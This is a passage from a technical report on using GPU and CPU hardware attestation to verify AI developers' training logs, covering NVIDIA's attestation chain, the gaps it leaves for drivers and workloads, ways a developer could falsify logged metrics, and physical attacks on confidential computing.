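NVIDIA publishes overviews of the system but keeps most of the firmware closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University pieced together how the system works on an H100, a chip from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. They intercepted traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip, read the open-source parts of the driver, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents, so some of their account is inference.

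### From a fused key to a working GPU

During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a private identity key into the fuses of each H100. Fuses are tiny links that the factory can blow only once, so the key is permanent. NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private one, according to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023).

The key is only useful if the chip starts in a trustworthy state. An H100 has several small processors for security and management, and they start in a fixed order:

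1. Some boards have an external security chip, made by Microchip, which checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor (FSP). The FSP's own read-only code also checks it.
2. The NVIDIA driver, running on the CPU, puts the next firmware in ordinary memory and sends the FSP its address, hashes and signatures.
3. The FSP copies the first part of this firmware, checks NVIDIA's signature and starts it on the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU.
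4. That first part loads and checks a larger program, which then takes over the GSP.
5. The GSP starts the Secure Processor (SEC2), which decrypts and checks data arriving from the CPU. The researchers couldn't observe this handover because it happens inside the chip.

A malicious driver could supply the wrong firmware in step 2, but the FSP would not start anything that NVIDIA hadn't signed. The order of steps varies between generations. On Blackwell, Hopper's successor, SEC2 can start the GSP.

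It isn't clear which processor produces the attestation report. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 produces it and is the only processor with access to the identity key, but according to a 2023 talk at GTC, NVIDIA's conference, the FSP produces it. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. The difference would matter to a government that wanted to audit the signing code, because the government would first have to find out where that code runs.

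*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that once the GPU firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset. Ordinary software on the host lacks this protection, so a program can change in memory after Linux has hashed its file.

### How the GPU signs its report

The identity key doesn't sign reports directly. At each full reset the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a separate attestation key. Schematically,

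(*ak*, *AK*) = KeyGen(*secret*, *m*(1), *m*(2), ...),

where *ak* is the private key, *AK* is the public key and each *m* is a firmware measurement. The same chip with the same firmware always derives the same pair, and different firmware gives a different pair. The identity key then signs a certificate for *AK*.

A verifier needs five certificates to get from the report to NVIDIA:

| Certificate | Supplied by | Role |
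|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | Contains *AK*, which checks the report's signature |
| Device identity | GPU | Identifies the individual chip |
| Provisioner | Driver | Vouches for the device identity |
| Model | Driver | Links the provisioner to the root |
| Root | Driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | NVIDIA's root of trust |

The substitution in the last row prevents a compromised driver from supplying a false root and a matching set of certificates. The verifier also uses an online NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

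The attestation report has 64 measurement records. Each contains the type and size of a measurement and the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored in flash memory on the GPU board.

An outsider needs reference values to interpret these hashes. NVIDIA publishes them in signed files called reference integrity manifests, one for each driver release and one for each VBIOS release. The verifier's software normally downloads the manifests automatically, but NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* also explains how to fetch one by hand with a developer account. The verifier checks each manifest's signature, compiles a list of allowed values and compares the report with it, record by record. It also checks that the two manifests don't both set a value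 for the same record. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

The comparison is sensitive to small physical changes. Some Hopper GPUs develop a faulty memory channel, which NVIDIA's diagnostics can switch off permanently by blowing a fuse. The GPU then works normally, but its measurements change. NVIDIA warned that drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognise the change, so a repaired GPU can fail attestation. On a large cluster, a verifier would have to investigate such failures without assuming that the developer had cheated.

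A matching hash shows that NVIDIA approved the firmware, but not what the firmware does. Most of the code is closed, so an outsider can't build it and confirm the hash. This matters little to a customer who already trusts NVIDIA, but it might matter more to a state checking a rival's log, especially if the rival is the United States, where NVIDIA is based.

### Three modes and the counters they leave readable

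GPUs also contain hardware counters that could provide evidence of training. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* lists counters for memory bandwidth, the activity of the processing units, and the activity of the tensor cores, which do the matrix arithmetic that dominates AI training. Tensor-core activity would be better evidence than GPU utilisation, because many kinds of work can keep a GPU busy without using its tensor cores much.

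Ansari thinks adapting the existing counters is the cheapest way to meter computation on a chip and could suit domestic regulation where cloud providers cooperate. But the most secure of the H100's three confidential-computing modes turns the counters off.

| Mode | Protection | Detailed performance counters |
|---|---|---|
| Off | No encryption or firewalls for confidential computing | Readable |
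| On | Full | Disabled |
| Developer tools | Reduced | Readable |

NVIDIA disables the performance counters because an attacker could use them as a side channel. Changes in memory traffic, for example, can reveal something about the model. Developers still need the counters to find out why a program is slow, so NVIDIA provides the third mode.

NVIDIA's descriptions of that third mode differ. Nertney says that encryption stays on and that everything is protected except the data paths the tools need. NVIDIA's announcement of the feature describes a partial mode "with security protections disabled". Either way, a verifier shouldn't treat it as full protection. The attestation report shows when a GPU is in this mode, so a developer can't use it secretly.

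Full protection also affects throughput metrics. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its operations guide that its profiler, Nsight Systems, doesn't work under full protection and that elapsed times from CUDA events are inaccurate. These events are markers in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, that programs often use to time work on the GPU. A logging agent in a confidential virtual machine would do better to time each training step on the CPU. The loss, reward and learning rate come from the training program, so these limits don't affect them.

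Reading the chip from outside the virtual machine doesn't work either. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that tried to read every address in the 16-megabyte window through which a host controls an H100, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential computing off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. Turning it on cut that to 0.02%, or 1,042 reads, and nearly all the others returned zero. NVIDIA hasn't documented what those 1,042 locations contain, and the researchers asked it to. The server's management controller, which technicians use for remote maintenance, gets only basic information about the card's health.

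In the fully protected mode, the host can't tamper with the logging agent, but the agent can't read the most informative counters. Turning protection off makes those counters readable but lets an administrator interfere with the agent. The attestation report contains no counter values in any mode, so even a genuine reading needs a signature from some other program.

### The driver gap

NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the driver, even though one of its two manifests is for the driver. In 2025 a user of NVIDIA's developer forum compiled and loaded a modified version of the driver for another purpose and found that the GPU still passed attestation. The user asked why in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

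NVIDIA replied that the GPU's VBIOS comes from flash memory and the driver loads the rest of the firmware. The GPU measures both sets of firmware, along with its fuses. The "driver" manifest therefore covers firmware that NVIDIA ships with the driver, and NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly".

The driver runs on the CPU, and a GPU has no reliable way to inspect the CPU's memory. But the driver relays requests for attestation reports, holds the keys to the encrypted link and delivers the training program's instructions to the GPU. Most GPU readings also reach a logging agent through the driver.

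If the driver version in the report is 590.48.01, the verifier knows that the GPU's firmware matches what NVIDIA released with that driver. The developer could still have changed the driver itself, so the verifier must measure the driver from the CPU side.

GPUs can also attest out of band, over a management connection that bypasses the virtual machine. This delivers the report without relying on the developer's driver, but the report doesn't verify the driver.

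### What the report leaves out

In *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran* (2026), another forum user asked whether attestation could identify the process, container or model running on a GPU at a given moment. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every field that NVIDIA's verification software can return in the current format, six for the overall result and 31 for each GPU. None of them identifies a process, a GPU program, a model or a training metric.

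Most of the 31 fields record whether a certificate, signature or manifest passed its check, and the rest describe the GPU. The values below come from a sample that Intel published for a Blackwell system in June 2026.

| Field | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Hardware model | GB100 |
| Individual chip | A 48-digit identifier |
| Driver version | 590.48.01 |
| VBIOS version | 97.00.D9.00.35 |
| Measurements match the manifests | Success |
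| Secure boot | On |
| Debugging | Disabled |

Suppose a developer trains a language model on this GPU on Monday and runs a weather simulation on Tuesday. If nobody changes the firmware or settings, every value in the table will be the same on both days.

A developer does control one input, the nonce. It is 32 bytes long, exactly the size of a SHA-256 hash, so a program could use it to get a GPU signature on a training log. Say that the verifier sends a random number *n* = `41af...` and the latest chain value in the log is *h* = `07d9...`. The program computes

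*N* = H(*n* ‖ *h*) = `b62e...`

and gives *N* to the GPU as its nonce. The GPU signs a report containing *N*. The verifier can recompute *N* and confirm that the report is recent and linked to this log.

But that link is weak because the GPU's report doesn't measure whatever supplied the nonce, whereas a processor's report on a confidential virtual machine measures the software that supplied the hash. A developer could get a signature for an invented log, or train on one GPU and get the signature from another that had been idle. The signature shows only that somebody with access to a genuine GPU had the log at a certain time.

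The GPU's report can now be compared with the five claims.

| Claim | Does the GPU's report support it? |
|---|---|
| Genuine chip | Yes, if the fused key is still secret |
| Known firmware | Yes, for firmware and settings that NVIDIA has chosen to measure |
| Known software | No; it covers neither the driver's code nor the training program |
| Metric computed from real training state | No; it contains no metric, weights or data |
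| Nothing left out | No; it describes one GPU when the GPU signs it and keeps no history of jobs |

Collecting more reports of this kind doesn't change the last three answers. NVIDIA's newer network cards and switches also produce attestation reports, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, but those reports concern identity, firmware and configuration as well.

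### Can the CPU's report fill the gap?

Supporters of confidential virtual machines can accept all of this because their approach doesn't rely on the GPU to identify the training program. The processor's report identifies the program, and the encrypted link connects the processor to the GPU.

Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are developing a common format for reports that combine CPU and GPU attestation. In the draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), the Intel part has four registers that software can extend while it runs and a 64-byte field for custom data. The GPU part has no equivalent of either. It gives the chip's manufacturer and model, the state of its certificates and the result of comparing its measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.

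A verifier would still have to read the details. In the draft's sample report, some of the GPU's firmware and its fuses have no matching reference values, but the GPU's overall status is still "affirming". The sample only illustrates the format, and real policies may be stricter. Kostal and colleagues kept it in the July 2026 version. They also state that a combined report reflects the system's security only at the time it was collected, and that any change of hardware requires a new report.

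More seriously, everything the verifier believes about the training software now depends on the CPU. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who compromises the confidential virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine holds the sensitive code and fully controls the GPU's configuration. The GPU's report would still pass, because its firmware would still be genuine. If the GPU kept its own record of the workload, an attacker would have to defeat both chips, which may come from different manufacturers.

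The claim that existing hardware is enough is defensible for a verifier that trusts Intel's or AMD's isolation. Accelerators currently attest only to their own identity and firmware, so a verifier that doesn't trust that isolation can't rely on the GPU instead.

### Accelerators compared

The table shows the position in December 2026. "Unknown" means that no primary document settles the point here, and shouldn't be read as "no".

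| Accelerator | Attests itself? | Who holds the root key? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper | Yes, since 2023 | NVIDIA | Yes, with NVIDIA's reference values |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | Yes; confidential computing on the B200 since August 2025 | NVIDIA | Yes, with NVIDIA's reference values |
| NVIDIA Rubin | Yes, according to NVIDIA | Unknown, probably NVIDIA | Unknown |
| AMD Instinct | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
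| Google TPU | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AWS Trainium | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Huawei Ascend | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Attestation covers nearly the same things on Hopper and Blackwell. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process and the resulting fields as identical to Hopper's, so Blackwell doesn't close any of the gaps above. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list confidential computing for a single B200 and for the RTX PRO 6000 server card (NVIDIA, 2025).

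Every checking service, including Intel's, gets its reference values from NVIDIA, so a "yes" in the last column means that outsiders can check NVIDIA's statements about its own chips.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin alongside Blackwell and Hopper as supporting confidential computing and advertises hardware-based attestation. The product page doesn't show which components the Rubin attestation report measures or whether the report has a field for software to use.

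The unknown cells matter because many developers train on other companies' chips. To fill them in, a manufacturer would have to publish its report format, root certificate and reference values. Secure boot alone wouldn't be enough, because it can stop a chip from running unsigned firmware without giving anyone else evidence of which firmware is running.

Google both designs TPUs and trains models on them, so if it holds the TPU's root key, it could certify a false device identity for a log of its own training. A Google Cloud customer's log would avoid this problem, as with a cloud provider's virtual TPM. For Google's own models, a verifier would need a root key that someone else controls, or evidence from outside the chips. The same applies to any other company that trains models on accelerators it makes.

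### What would settle the question

Attestation would gain the most from a GPU register that software could extend with hashes of its workload. The register could follow the same rule as a TPM register, with one hash for each program the GPU was about to run. If the signed report included the register's value, a verifier with a list of the programs could recompute the value and learn what the GPU had loaded.

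The H100's measurement store already supports an extend operation, but each slot is assigned to a particular piece of NVIDIA's code. NVIDIA might therefore be able to use a firmware update to add a slot for workloads. Outsiders can't tell from the published design whether that would work.

If the driver computed the hash, a modified driver could submit the hash of an approved program and then load a different one. The GPU's firmware could prevent this by hashing each program on arrival. It would have to hash a program only once, however many times the GPU ran it, so the slowdown would probably be small. The harder problem may be that training frameworks often compile new GPU programs during a run, so the verifier would need reference values for code that didn't exist when the run began.

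This register would identify the code. If the training program also extended the register with the log's latest chain value, the same GPU report would cover both the code and the log. The verifier would still have to read the code to confirm that it calculated the loss correctly.

NVIDIA could also include a few counter totals in the report. Suppose a developer's log implies 2.4 × 10^20 operations on each GPU in a week, about 40% of what a chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second could do. The verifier requests a report at the beginning and end of the week and subtracts the first total from the second. A difference close to 2.4 × 10^20 would be consistent with the log, while 5 × 10^20 would suggest that about half of the GPU's operations went to something else. A weekly total should reveal far less about the model than the detailed readings that NVIDIA disables, so the side-channel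 objection seems weaker here. As with a count of workload certificates, the developer must not be able to reset the total.

The standards now being drafted don't include any of these additions. IETF's *An EAT Profile for Device Attestation* (2025), a draft format for GPUs and other devices attached to confidential virtual machines, requires evidence of the device's identity and the state of its firmware and configuration. *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026) proposes a single signed report for a whole server, with hashes of the evidence from each device. That would make it easier to show which GPUs were in which server, but it would add no information about the workload beyond what is in the evidence it combines.

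To demonstrate progress, a manufacturer could use the same accelerator to run two training programs that differ by one line, request an attestation report during each run, and compare the measurements. On an H100 today, the measurements should be identical.

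## Whether false numbers can enter before the signature

A signature protects a number only after signing. If a log gives the loss at step 12,000 as 2.314, the verifier still needs to know what could have changed the value between the GPU that calculated it and the agent that signed it.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, treats checking that a stored record matches the training software's output as a separate problem from checking that the software did the right calculation. The record can match the output exactly even if the calculation was wrong.

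### The path of one loss value

Suppose that a developer trains a language model in a confidential virtual machine joined to a GPU. The GPU calculates the loss for a batch of *N* tokens, which are words or parts of words:

loss = −(1/*N*) × [log *p*(1) + log *p*(2) + ... + log *p*(*N*)],

where *p*(*j*) is the probability that the model gave to the correct token in position *j*. A loss of 2.314 means that this probability was typically about 10%.

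The training script then copies the number from the GPU to the virtual machine. Libraries may average it with losses from other GPUs or smooth it over several steps. The script passes the result to the logging agent, which adds it to the signed record. The script usually also sends a copy to a tracker for the dashboard.

The table lists what a verifier should check along the way.

| Link | Who controls it | Does attestation cover it? | Safeguard |
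|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer; the host controls the disk | Only if approved software hashes the data | Hash each record as training reads it |
| Settings | Developer | Only if they are in the measured image or the signed log | Sign the settings at the start and log every change |
| Training script | Developer | Yes, if it is in the measured image | Review the source, or take the loss from an approved module |
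| Libraries | Outside maintainers, but the developer can modify them | Yes, if they are in the measured image | Build fixed versions from public source code |
| GPU driver | NVIDIA writes it; the developer installs it | By the processor's report, not the GPU's | Include the driver in the measured image and check it when it loads |
| CPU–GPU link | Host | Attestation identifies both ends, but doesn't cover the traffic | Encrypt and authenticate all traffic, including control data |
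| Logging agent | Developer and verifier agree on it | Yes, if it is in the measured image | Keep it small and restrict which programs can send it values |
| Tracker | Developer or tracking company | No | Draw the curve from the signed records, not the dashboard |

The user in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* suggested using either IMA or dm-verity for the driver. Dm-verity is a Linux feature that checks each block of a disk against known hashes as the machine reads it.

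The developer controls most of the links in the table. The host, meaning everything on the server outside the confidential virtual machine, controls only the disk and the connection to the GPU.

### Tampering by the host

Confidential computing is meant to keep the host out of a customer's virtual machine. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) describe the attacker as an intruder or a malicious cloud administrator who wants to read or alter the virtual machine's code and data.

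Gu and colleagues (2026) scanned an H100's control registers and found that 99.78% of the fields read as zero in protected mode, but 1,042 still returned values.

The scan is good evidence that the host loses most of its view of the GPU, but it doesn't show whether the host can alter a metric. The scan read the registers but did not try to change them. A zero could mean that the GPU is hiding a register or that no register exists at that address. The training loss is in the GPU's protected memory, which the host can't access directly.

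The loss has to leave that memory to reach the log. The GPU and the virtual machine exchange data through a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can read and change. Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of traffic through this buffer. In the parts they could inspect, encryption or signatures protected the contents of commands and most bulk data, but some queue pointers, message headers and completion signals had no protection.

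The researchers say a host could use this exposed control data to infer what the GPU is doing. It might also reorder, repeat or drop some management commands, although in at least one of the affected channels, signatures should stop it from inserting altered ones. The researchers don't report changing the result of a calculation.

Exposing control data therefore does not necessarily expose the metrics. If encryption protects the loss on its way to the virtual machine, a host would have to forge a message without the key to change 2.314 to 2.114. Interfering with management commands seems more likely to crash a run than to produce a believable false loss, but the researchers did not test this. A host can also slow or stop a job, and an accurate log would then show lower throughput.

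The most important path for the loss runs through CUDA and is also the least understood. Training programs use CUDA to send weights, data and code to the GPU and to get results back, but the main CUDA software is closed source. Gu and colleagues saw it collect encryption keys and could list what it should encrypt, but they couldn't confirm that it does so. They rated the security of this path as unknown. NVIDIA could settle the question by letting independent reviewers inspect the code.

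These results come from single-GPU virtual machines with two driver versions. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA, so later software may behave differently. Su and colleagues call hardware attestation an "important but incomplete trust boundary", citing other research on risks from the host and the processor's internal design.

A developer that runs its own servers is also the host and could try any of this. But it also writes the training script, so it could more easily falsify the numbers there.

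### A log that always reports a loss of 2

Suppose that the script trains the model normally but sends the logging agent the number 2.000 at every step:

`step=1000  loss=2.000`

`step=1001  loss=2.000`

`step=1002  loss=2.000`

The processor's certificate is genuine, and the launch measurement matches the image the developer submitted. The GPU passes attestation, the signatures are valid, and the hash chain has no breaks. All these results are correct because the declared software ran and reported 2.000, but that number is unrelated to the model.

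A flat line would look suspicious, but a script could just as easily report a smooth, falling curve. Protecting the script from the host doesn't help, because the developer wrote it.

A reviewer can trace the logged value back through the source code and find that it comes from a fixed number instead of the loss function. The review is easier if the developer splits the training code into separate parts, as Baker and colleagues propose for replay. The developer could still use a faster version for the real run if both versions gave similar enough results.

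The verifier can also store the code securely and review it again years later with better tools. The launch measurement prevents the developer from substituting a cleaner script in the meantime. Baker and colleagues think the prospect of later review might deter some cheating.

**An approved metric module.** The verifier can avoid relying on the script's number by approving a small program that calculates the loss itself. At a checkpoint, the module would take the weights *W*(*i*) and the next batch of data *d*(*i*), and produce

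*r*(*i*) = (*i*, H(*W*(*i*)), H(*d*(*i*)), loss(*W*(*i*), *d*(*i*))).

The module has no input for a loss value, so the script can't give it a constant. The logging agent would accept losses only from this module.

The *Laminator* prototype by Duddu and colleagues already does this for accuracy. An approved script runs a model on a test set, counts the correct answers and reports

A module for the loss would have to run the developer's model code, which could also be rigged, so the module should take only the predictions from that code and calculate the loss itself. A language model's input text includes the tokens it is meant to predict, so model code that looked ahead could achieve an impossibly good loss. The module can test for this by cutting the text off at a random point and checking that the earlier predictions stay the same, apart from rounding.

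Calculating a loss takes roughly a third of the arithmetic in a training step, so repeating the calculation at every step would add about a third to the computation. Repeating it once every 100 steps would add about 0.3%. Hashing the weights of a large model can take longer than a step, which is another reason to run the module only at checkpoints.

Recalculating the loss from the weights saved at step 1000 would also expose a hard-coded value. If the verifier gets 2.871 and rounding explains a difference of at most 0.002, the logged value of 2.000 is false. The verifier must use its own loss function, because a developer's function that always returns 2.000 would reproduce the false value.

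Checking a particular run for false values is easier than searching for every possible backdoor. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier only has to find misbehaviour on the data the developer declared, and can ignore hidden code that never became active.

A model may be too large to recompute inside a protected environment. *Trusting What You Cannot See* divides the model into blocks of layers, records the values that pass between them and gives the client hashes of those values. The client later picks a few blocks and steps to recompute. To check a logged loss, the client could start with the last block, but it would also have to sample earlier blocks, because the loss can be computed correctly from false inputs.

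Neither a metric module nor a recomputed loss proves that the weights came from this run. A developer could give the module a better model from an earlier run, and the module would report that model's true loss. The verifier therefore also has to replay some training between checkpoints and compare the final checkpoint with the model the developer delivers.

### What a launch measurement can miss

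Reviewing source code helps only if the reviewed code is the code that runs. Guo and colleagues note that an attestation at launch would not reveal that someone skipped a step in a later round of training. Settings, interpreted code and code compiled during the run make this problem worse.

The same script can report different losses with different settings. Suppose a batch contains one text of 900 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another of 100 tokens with an average loss of 4.0. The average over all tokens is 2.2, but the average of the two texts is 3.0. Both are legitimate ways to report the loss, but a developer who switched from averaging over texts to averaging over tokens halfway through a run could make the loss on this batch fall from 3.0 to 2.2 without improving the model. If the setting comes from a file outside the measured image, changing it doesn't alter the launch measurement.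 The agent should therefore sign the settings with the first record and log any change before it takes effect.

Verifiers should also look for files that are exempt from checking. Gramine, the software that Duddu and colleagues use to run Python in a protected environment, checks "trusted" files against known hashes but doesn't check "allowed" files. The list of both kinds is part of the measurement, so a verifier can read it and refuse an image that leaves code or settings unchecked.

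A running Python program can replace its own functions, so one library can redefine a logging function that another library uses while the files on disk keep their approved hashes. Liu and Sharma faced this problem in *Training Witnesses*, where later operations could change the Python state that their checking program shares with the training code. They monitor the structure of the code for such changes, but describe this protection as best-effort.

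Running the metric module in a separate process or virtual machine would be safer, because the training script couldn't alter it there. *VerifiableFL* goes further by giving each training task its own protected environment and code measurement. An auditor compares every measurement with a list of approved tasks. Most of the framework stays outside these environments, so the auditor has less code to trust. Using the module directly as the training step's loss function would save computation, but the module would then share memory with the code it was supposed to check.

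A launch measurement also cannot cover the GPU programs that training frameworks compile during a run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an EQTY Lab design in which a session key signs these programs as they load, but someone still has to decide whether they are acceptable.

Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* makes use of the compilation step. JAX and PyTorch, two common training frameworks, can export a weight update as a self-contained program with no hidden state. The method captures this program and replays it, so the verifier doesn't have to predict its hash before the run. This works well for checking weight updates. However, the line of Python that sends a loss to the log can remain outside the exported program, so the replay could match perfectly even if the logged losses were just constants.

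### Is a small module easier to review?

Supporters of approved modules reply that the verifier doesn't need to understand the whole training stack. The developer can change the model, the data pipeline and the optimiser every week while the module that calculates the loss stays the same. Many developers could share one module, and outside experts could examine it in public.

Baker and colleagues offer some evidence that smaller programs are easier to secure. Linux has millions of lines of code, and people have found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years, despite decades of scrutiny. Some open-source hypervisors expose only tens of thousands of lines to attack. One security expert told Baker and colleagues that such a hypervisor would be suitable for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. Smaller programs are also better candidates for formal verification, which proves mathematically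 that code behaves as specified.

But a short module can depend on a lot of other software. The measurement in the *Laminator* prototype covers PyTorch and every other file in the protected environment, because a fault in any of them could change the result. A GPU version would also depend on the driver and CUDA. The module's main benefit is probably that the verifier doesn't have to review the developer's private logging code, but the verifier still has to trust the shared software the module runs on.

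Duddu and colleagues evaluated their prototype's speed, its support for many verifiers and the range of properties it can attest. To show that a module is easier to review, someone would have to run a different test:

1. Give reviewers 40 complete training stacks, half of which misreport the loss, and record how many they identify and how long they take.
2. Give other reviewers 40 versions of the module, half of them with planted faults, and record the same results.
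3. Let an attacking team change everything the developer would control, and see whether it can make the correct module sign a loss that differs from an independent calculation by more than rounding error.
4. Repeat the test after several months of ordinary software updates and count how much code needs a new review.

The supporters would have a strong case if reviewers found more faults in the module in less time and the attackers failed. If the attackers succeeded through PyTorch or the driver, the module's small size would be misleading.

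### Which metrics can be bound to a run

A metric is easiest to bind if someone can calculate it again from saved inputs.

| Metric | How well can it be bound? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint hash | Well | Anyone with the file can hash it again |
| Loss on a saved batch | Well | The verifier can recalculate it, apart from rounding |
| Accuracy on a fixed test set | Well | An approved program can recalculate it |
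| Learning rate | Fairly well | Replaying with a false rate should lead to different weights |
| Reward from a saved program | Fairly well | The verifier can score the same answers again |
| Throughput | Partly | Outside evidence can check it only approximately |
| GPU utilisation and hardware counters | Partly | The reading comes through the driver, and nobody can repeat that moment |
| Reward from an outside environment | Poorly | The source may have changed, or may have lied |
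| Free-text labels | Poorly | There is no calculation to repeat |

An attested driver and agent make a hardware counter more credible, but full protection on an H100 turns off the most detailed counters.

Some rewards are easier to verify than others. If a model earns 1 point for writing a program that passes a fixed set of tests, the verifier can save the program and rerun the tests. If the reward comes from a person's rating or a live website, a hash can show which reply the training software received, but not whether the reply was honest, because the developer could, for example, run the website.

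Duddu and colleagues rely on certificates from outside organisations for claims that a calculation can't settle, such as where a dataset came from. A company that supplies human ratings could similarly sign each rating before sending it. The developer then couldn't alter the ratings unnoticed, but the verifier would have to trust the company and check that the log didn't omit unfavourable ratings.

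Free-text labels are the hardest to check. If a developer names a run "baseline, no safety data", a signature can show that the label hasn't changed since the agent signed it. The verifier has to examine the training data to find out whether the label is true.

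## Whether the signing keys can be trusted when the developer owns the machines

An approved metric module is useful only if nobody else can sign in its name. A developer who copies the signing key out of a chip can sign any log without needing a rigged script. A developer can also get a genuine chip to sign for work that ran somewhere else. Both attacks are much easier for a developer who owns the machines.

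### What manufacturers promise about physical access

In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) promises less protection against physical attacks than against software attacks. Against software attacks, it promises to keep data secret, detect changes and block replay, in which an attacker puts old data back. Against someone with physical access, it promises only partial secrecy and no protection from replay. TDX partially protects against physical changes to memory in one of its two modes and gives no such protection in the other.

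AMD takes a similar position. In AMD slides from 2021, Singh listed "advanced physical attacks" on a running system among the things SEV-SNP does not protect against.

NVIDIA promises more protection against physical attacks than the CPU makers do. Nertney and Mandakolathur put "basic" physical attacks in scope and "sophisticated" ones out of scope, and they count devices that intercept data on its way to the GPU or to memory as basic. In confidential-computing mode, the GPU also disables a debugging port. But NVIDIA relies on the CPU to protect the server's own memory, and the CPU makers don't promise full protection against everything NVIDIA calls basic. The verifier should rely only on what the CPU makers promise, because the logging agent keeps its signing key in the server's memory.

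### A genuine GPU report from the wrong machine

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025 and 2026) reports that researchers with under $1,000 of equipment obtained attestation keys from processors and passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation for work that was running unprotected.

The manufacturers didn't consider this a breach of their security guarantees. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), likewise leaves the company's earlier position unchanged. Intel also indicated to the researchers that no microcode update could change how current processors encrypt memory, so a verifier can't solve the problem by requiring the latest patches.

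The security expert Bruce Schneier was unimpressed by this defence, arguing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat such technology should withstand. Chuang and colleagues attributed the problem to a mismatch between design and use. Manufacturers designed the server versions for data centres whose operators provide physical security, but some blockchain services use them to avoid trusting operators at all. A verifier of training logs is in the same position as those services when the developer operates the machines.

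The GPU report in the experiment was genuine but came from a different computer, so a verifier has to bind each GPU report to the machine that presents it. In the confidential virtual machine design, the processor does this by signing a hash of the GPU's report. This works only while the processor's key is secret, because anyone who steals it can sign the hash of any GPU's report.

If an inspector has recorded which GPUs are in which server, the verifier can reject any other pairing, because Intel's certificates identify the individual processor and NVIDIA's reports identify the individual GPU. This would stop a developer from using reports from GPUs elsewhere, but it wouldn't expose a forged processor report that listed the right GPUs.

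Newer hardware can protect the connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe two standards, TDISP and IDE, that bring the GPU inside the confidential virtual machine's protection and encrypt the link against physical attack. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support the standards. In August 2025 NVIDIA still described this as a future option for its B100 and B200 GPUs. NVIDIA now advertises a single security domain covering the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in its Vera Rubin NVL72 system. Since NVIDIA makes both kinds of chip, it could have each GPU's report identify its CPU, but NVIDIA would then probably hold both root keys.

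### The security record, and signs of improvement

*TEE.fail* is one of a long series of hardware security failures. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues called the record of hardware security features "mixed at best". They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Other attacks needed few resources. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel TPM that had a high security certification, which suggests that host signing may also be vulnerable. Apple, SpaceX and NVIDIA have all shipped flawed versions of secure boot.

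Baker and colleagues also criticise how hardware companies look for flaws. Academics told Baker's team that these companies rarely hire leading security laboratories to attack their products. NVIDIA had no bug bounty programme to pay outsiders who report flaws. Companies that had such a programme rarely offered over $100,000, even for a critical hardware flaw. A false record of a frontier training run could be worth far more than that to the developer.

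Some of this evidence is ambiguous. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 vulnerabilities discovered in its hardware in 2024. Baker and colleagues see this as a sign that outsiders do too little testing, but it could also mean that Intel's staff are good at it. A high count may likewise reflect a more thorough search rather than less secure hardware. They also criticize NVIDIA's GPUs for lacking a region reserved for security functions, though how far that applies to the H100 depends on how well NVIDIA has isolated the chip's security processors.

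Other signs that security is improving are clearer. People routinely bypassed secure boot on iPhones in the early and mid-2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. AMD has also begun to fix some problems it doesn't consider its responsibility. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that needs physical access and falls outside the SEV-SNP threat model, but AMD still released mitigations in December 2025.

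New flaws keep appearing. In February, AMD (2026) published another list for its server processors, including one in its confidential-computing firmware that a privileged local attacker could exploit. Flaws that require such privileges usually receive lower severity scores, but a developer that runs its own servers already has them.

### Who issues and revokes the keys

A thief with one chip's key can impersonate only that chip. The key can sign any number of reports, but they all carry the same chip's identity, so a verifier that expects 1,000 different processors would notice the duplicates. Someone with the manufacturer's root key, however, could certify 1,000 processors that don't exist.

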